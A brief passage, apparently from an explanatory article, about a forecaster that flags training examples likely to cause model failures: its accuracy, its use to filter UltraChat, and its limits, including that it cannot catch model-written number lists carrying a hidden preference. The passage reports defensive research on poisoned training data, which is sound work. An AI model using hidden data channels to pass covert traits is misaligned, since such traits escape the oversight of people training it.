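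Its probabilities were also fairly accurate. Their average squared error was 0.134, a modest improvement over the roughly 0.17 that would come from always answering 22%, the actual share of failures in the test. The benchmark measures failures with multiple-choice questions, and each of its datasets has only about 1,000 examples. Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. Models trained on the filtered data usually did better on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether they behaved better in longer conversations.

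The forecaster also needs someone to name the possible failures in advance and relies on a language model to find something wrong in the text. The benchmark does not include number lists written by a model with a hidden preference, in which a reader would see only numbers.
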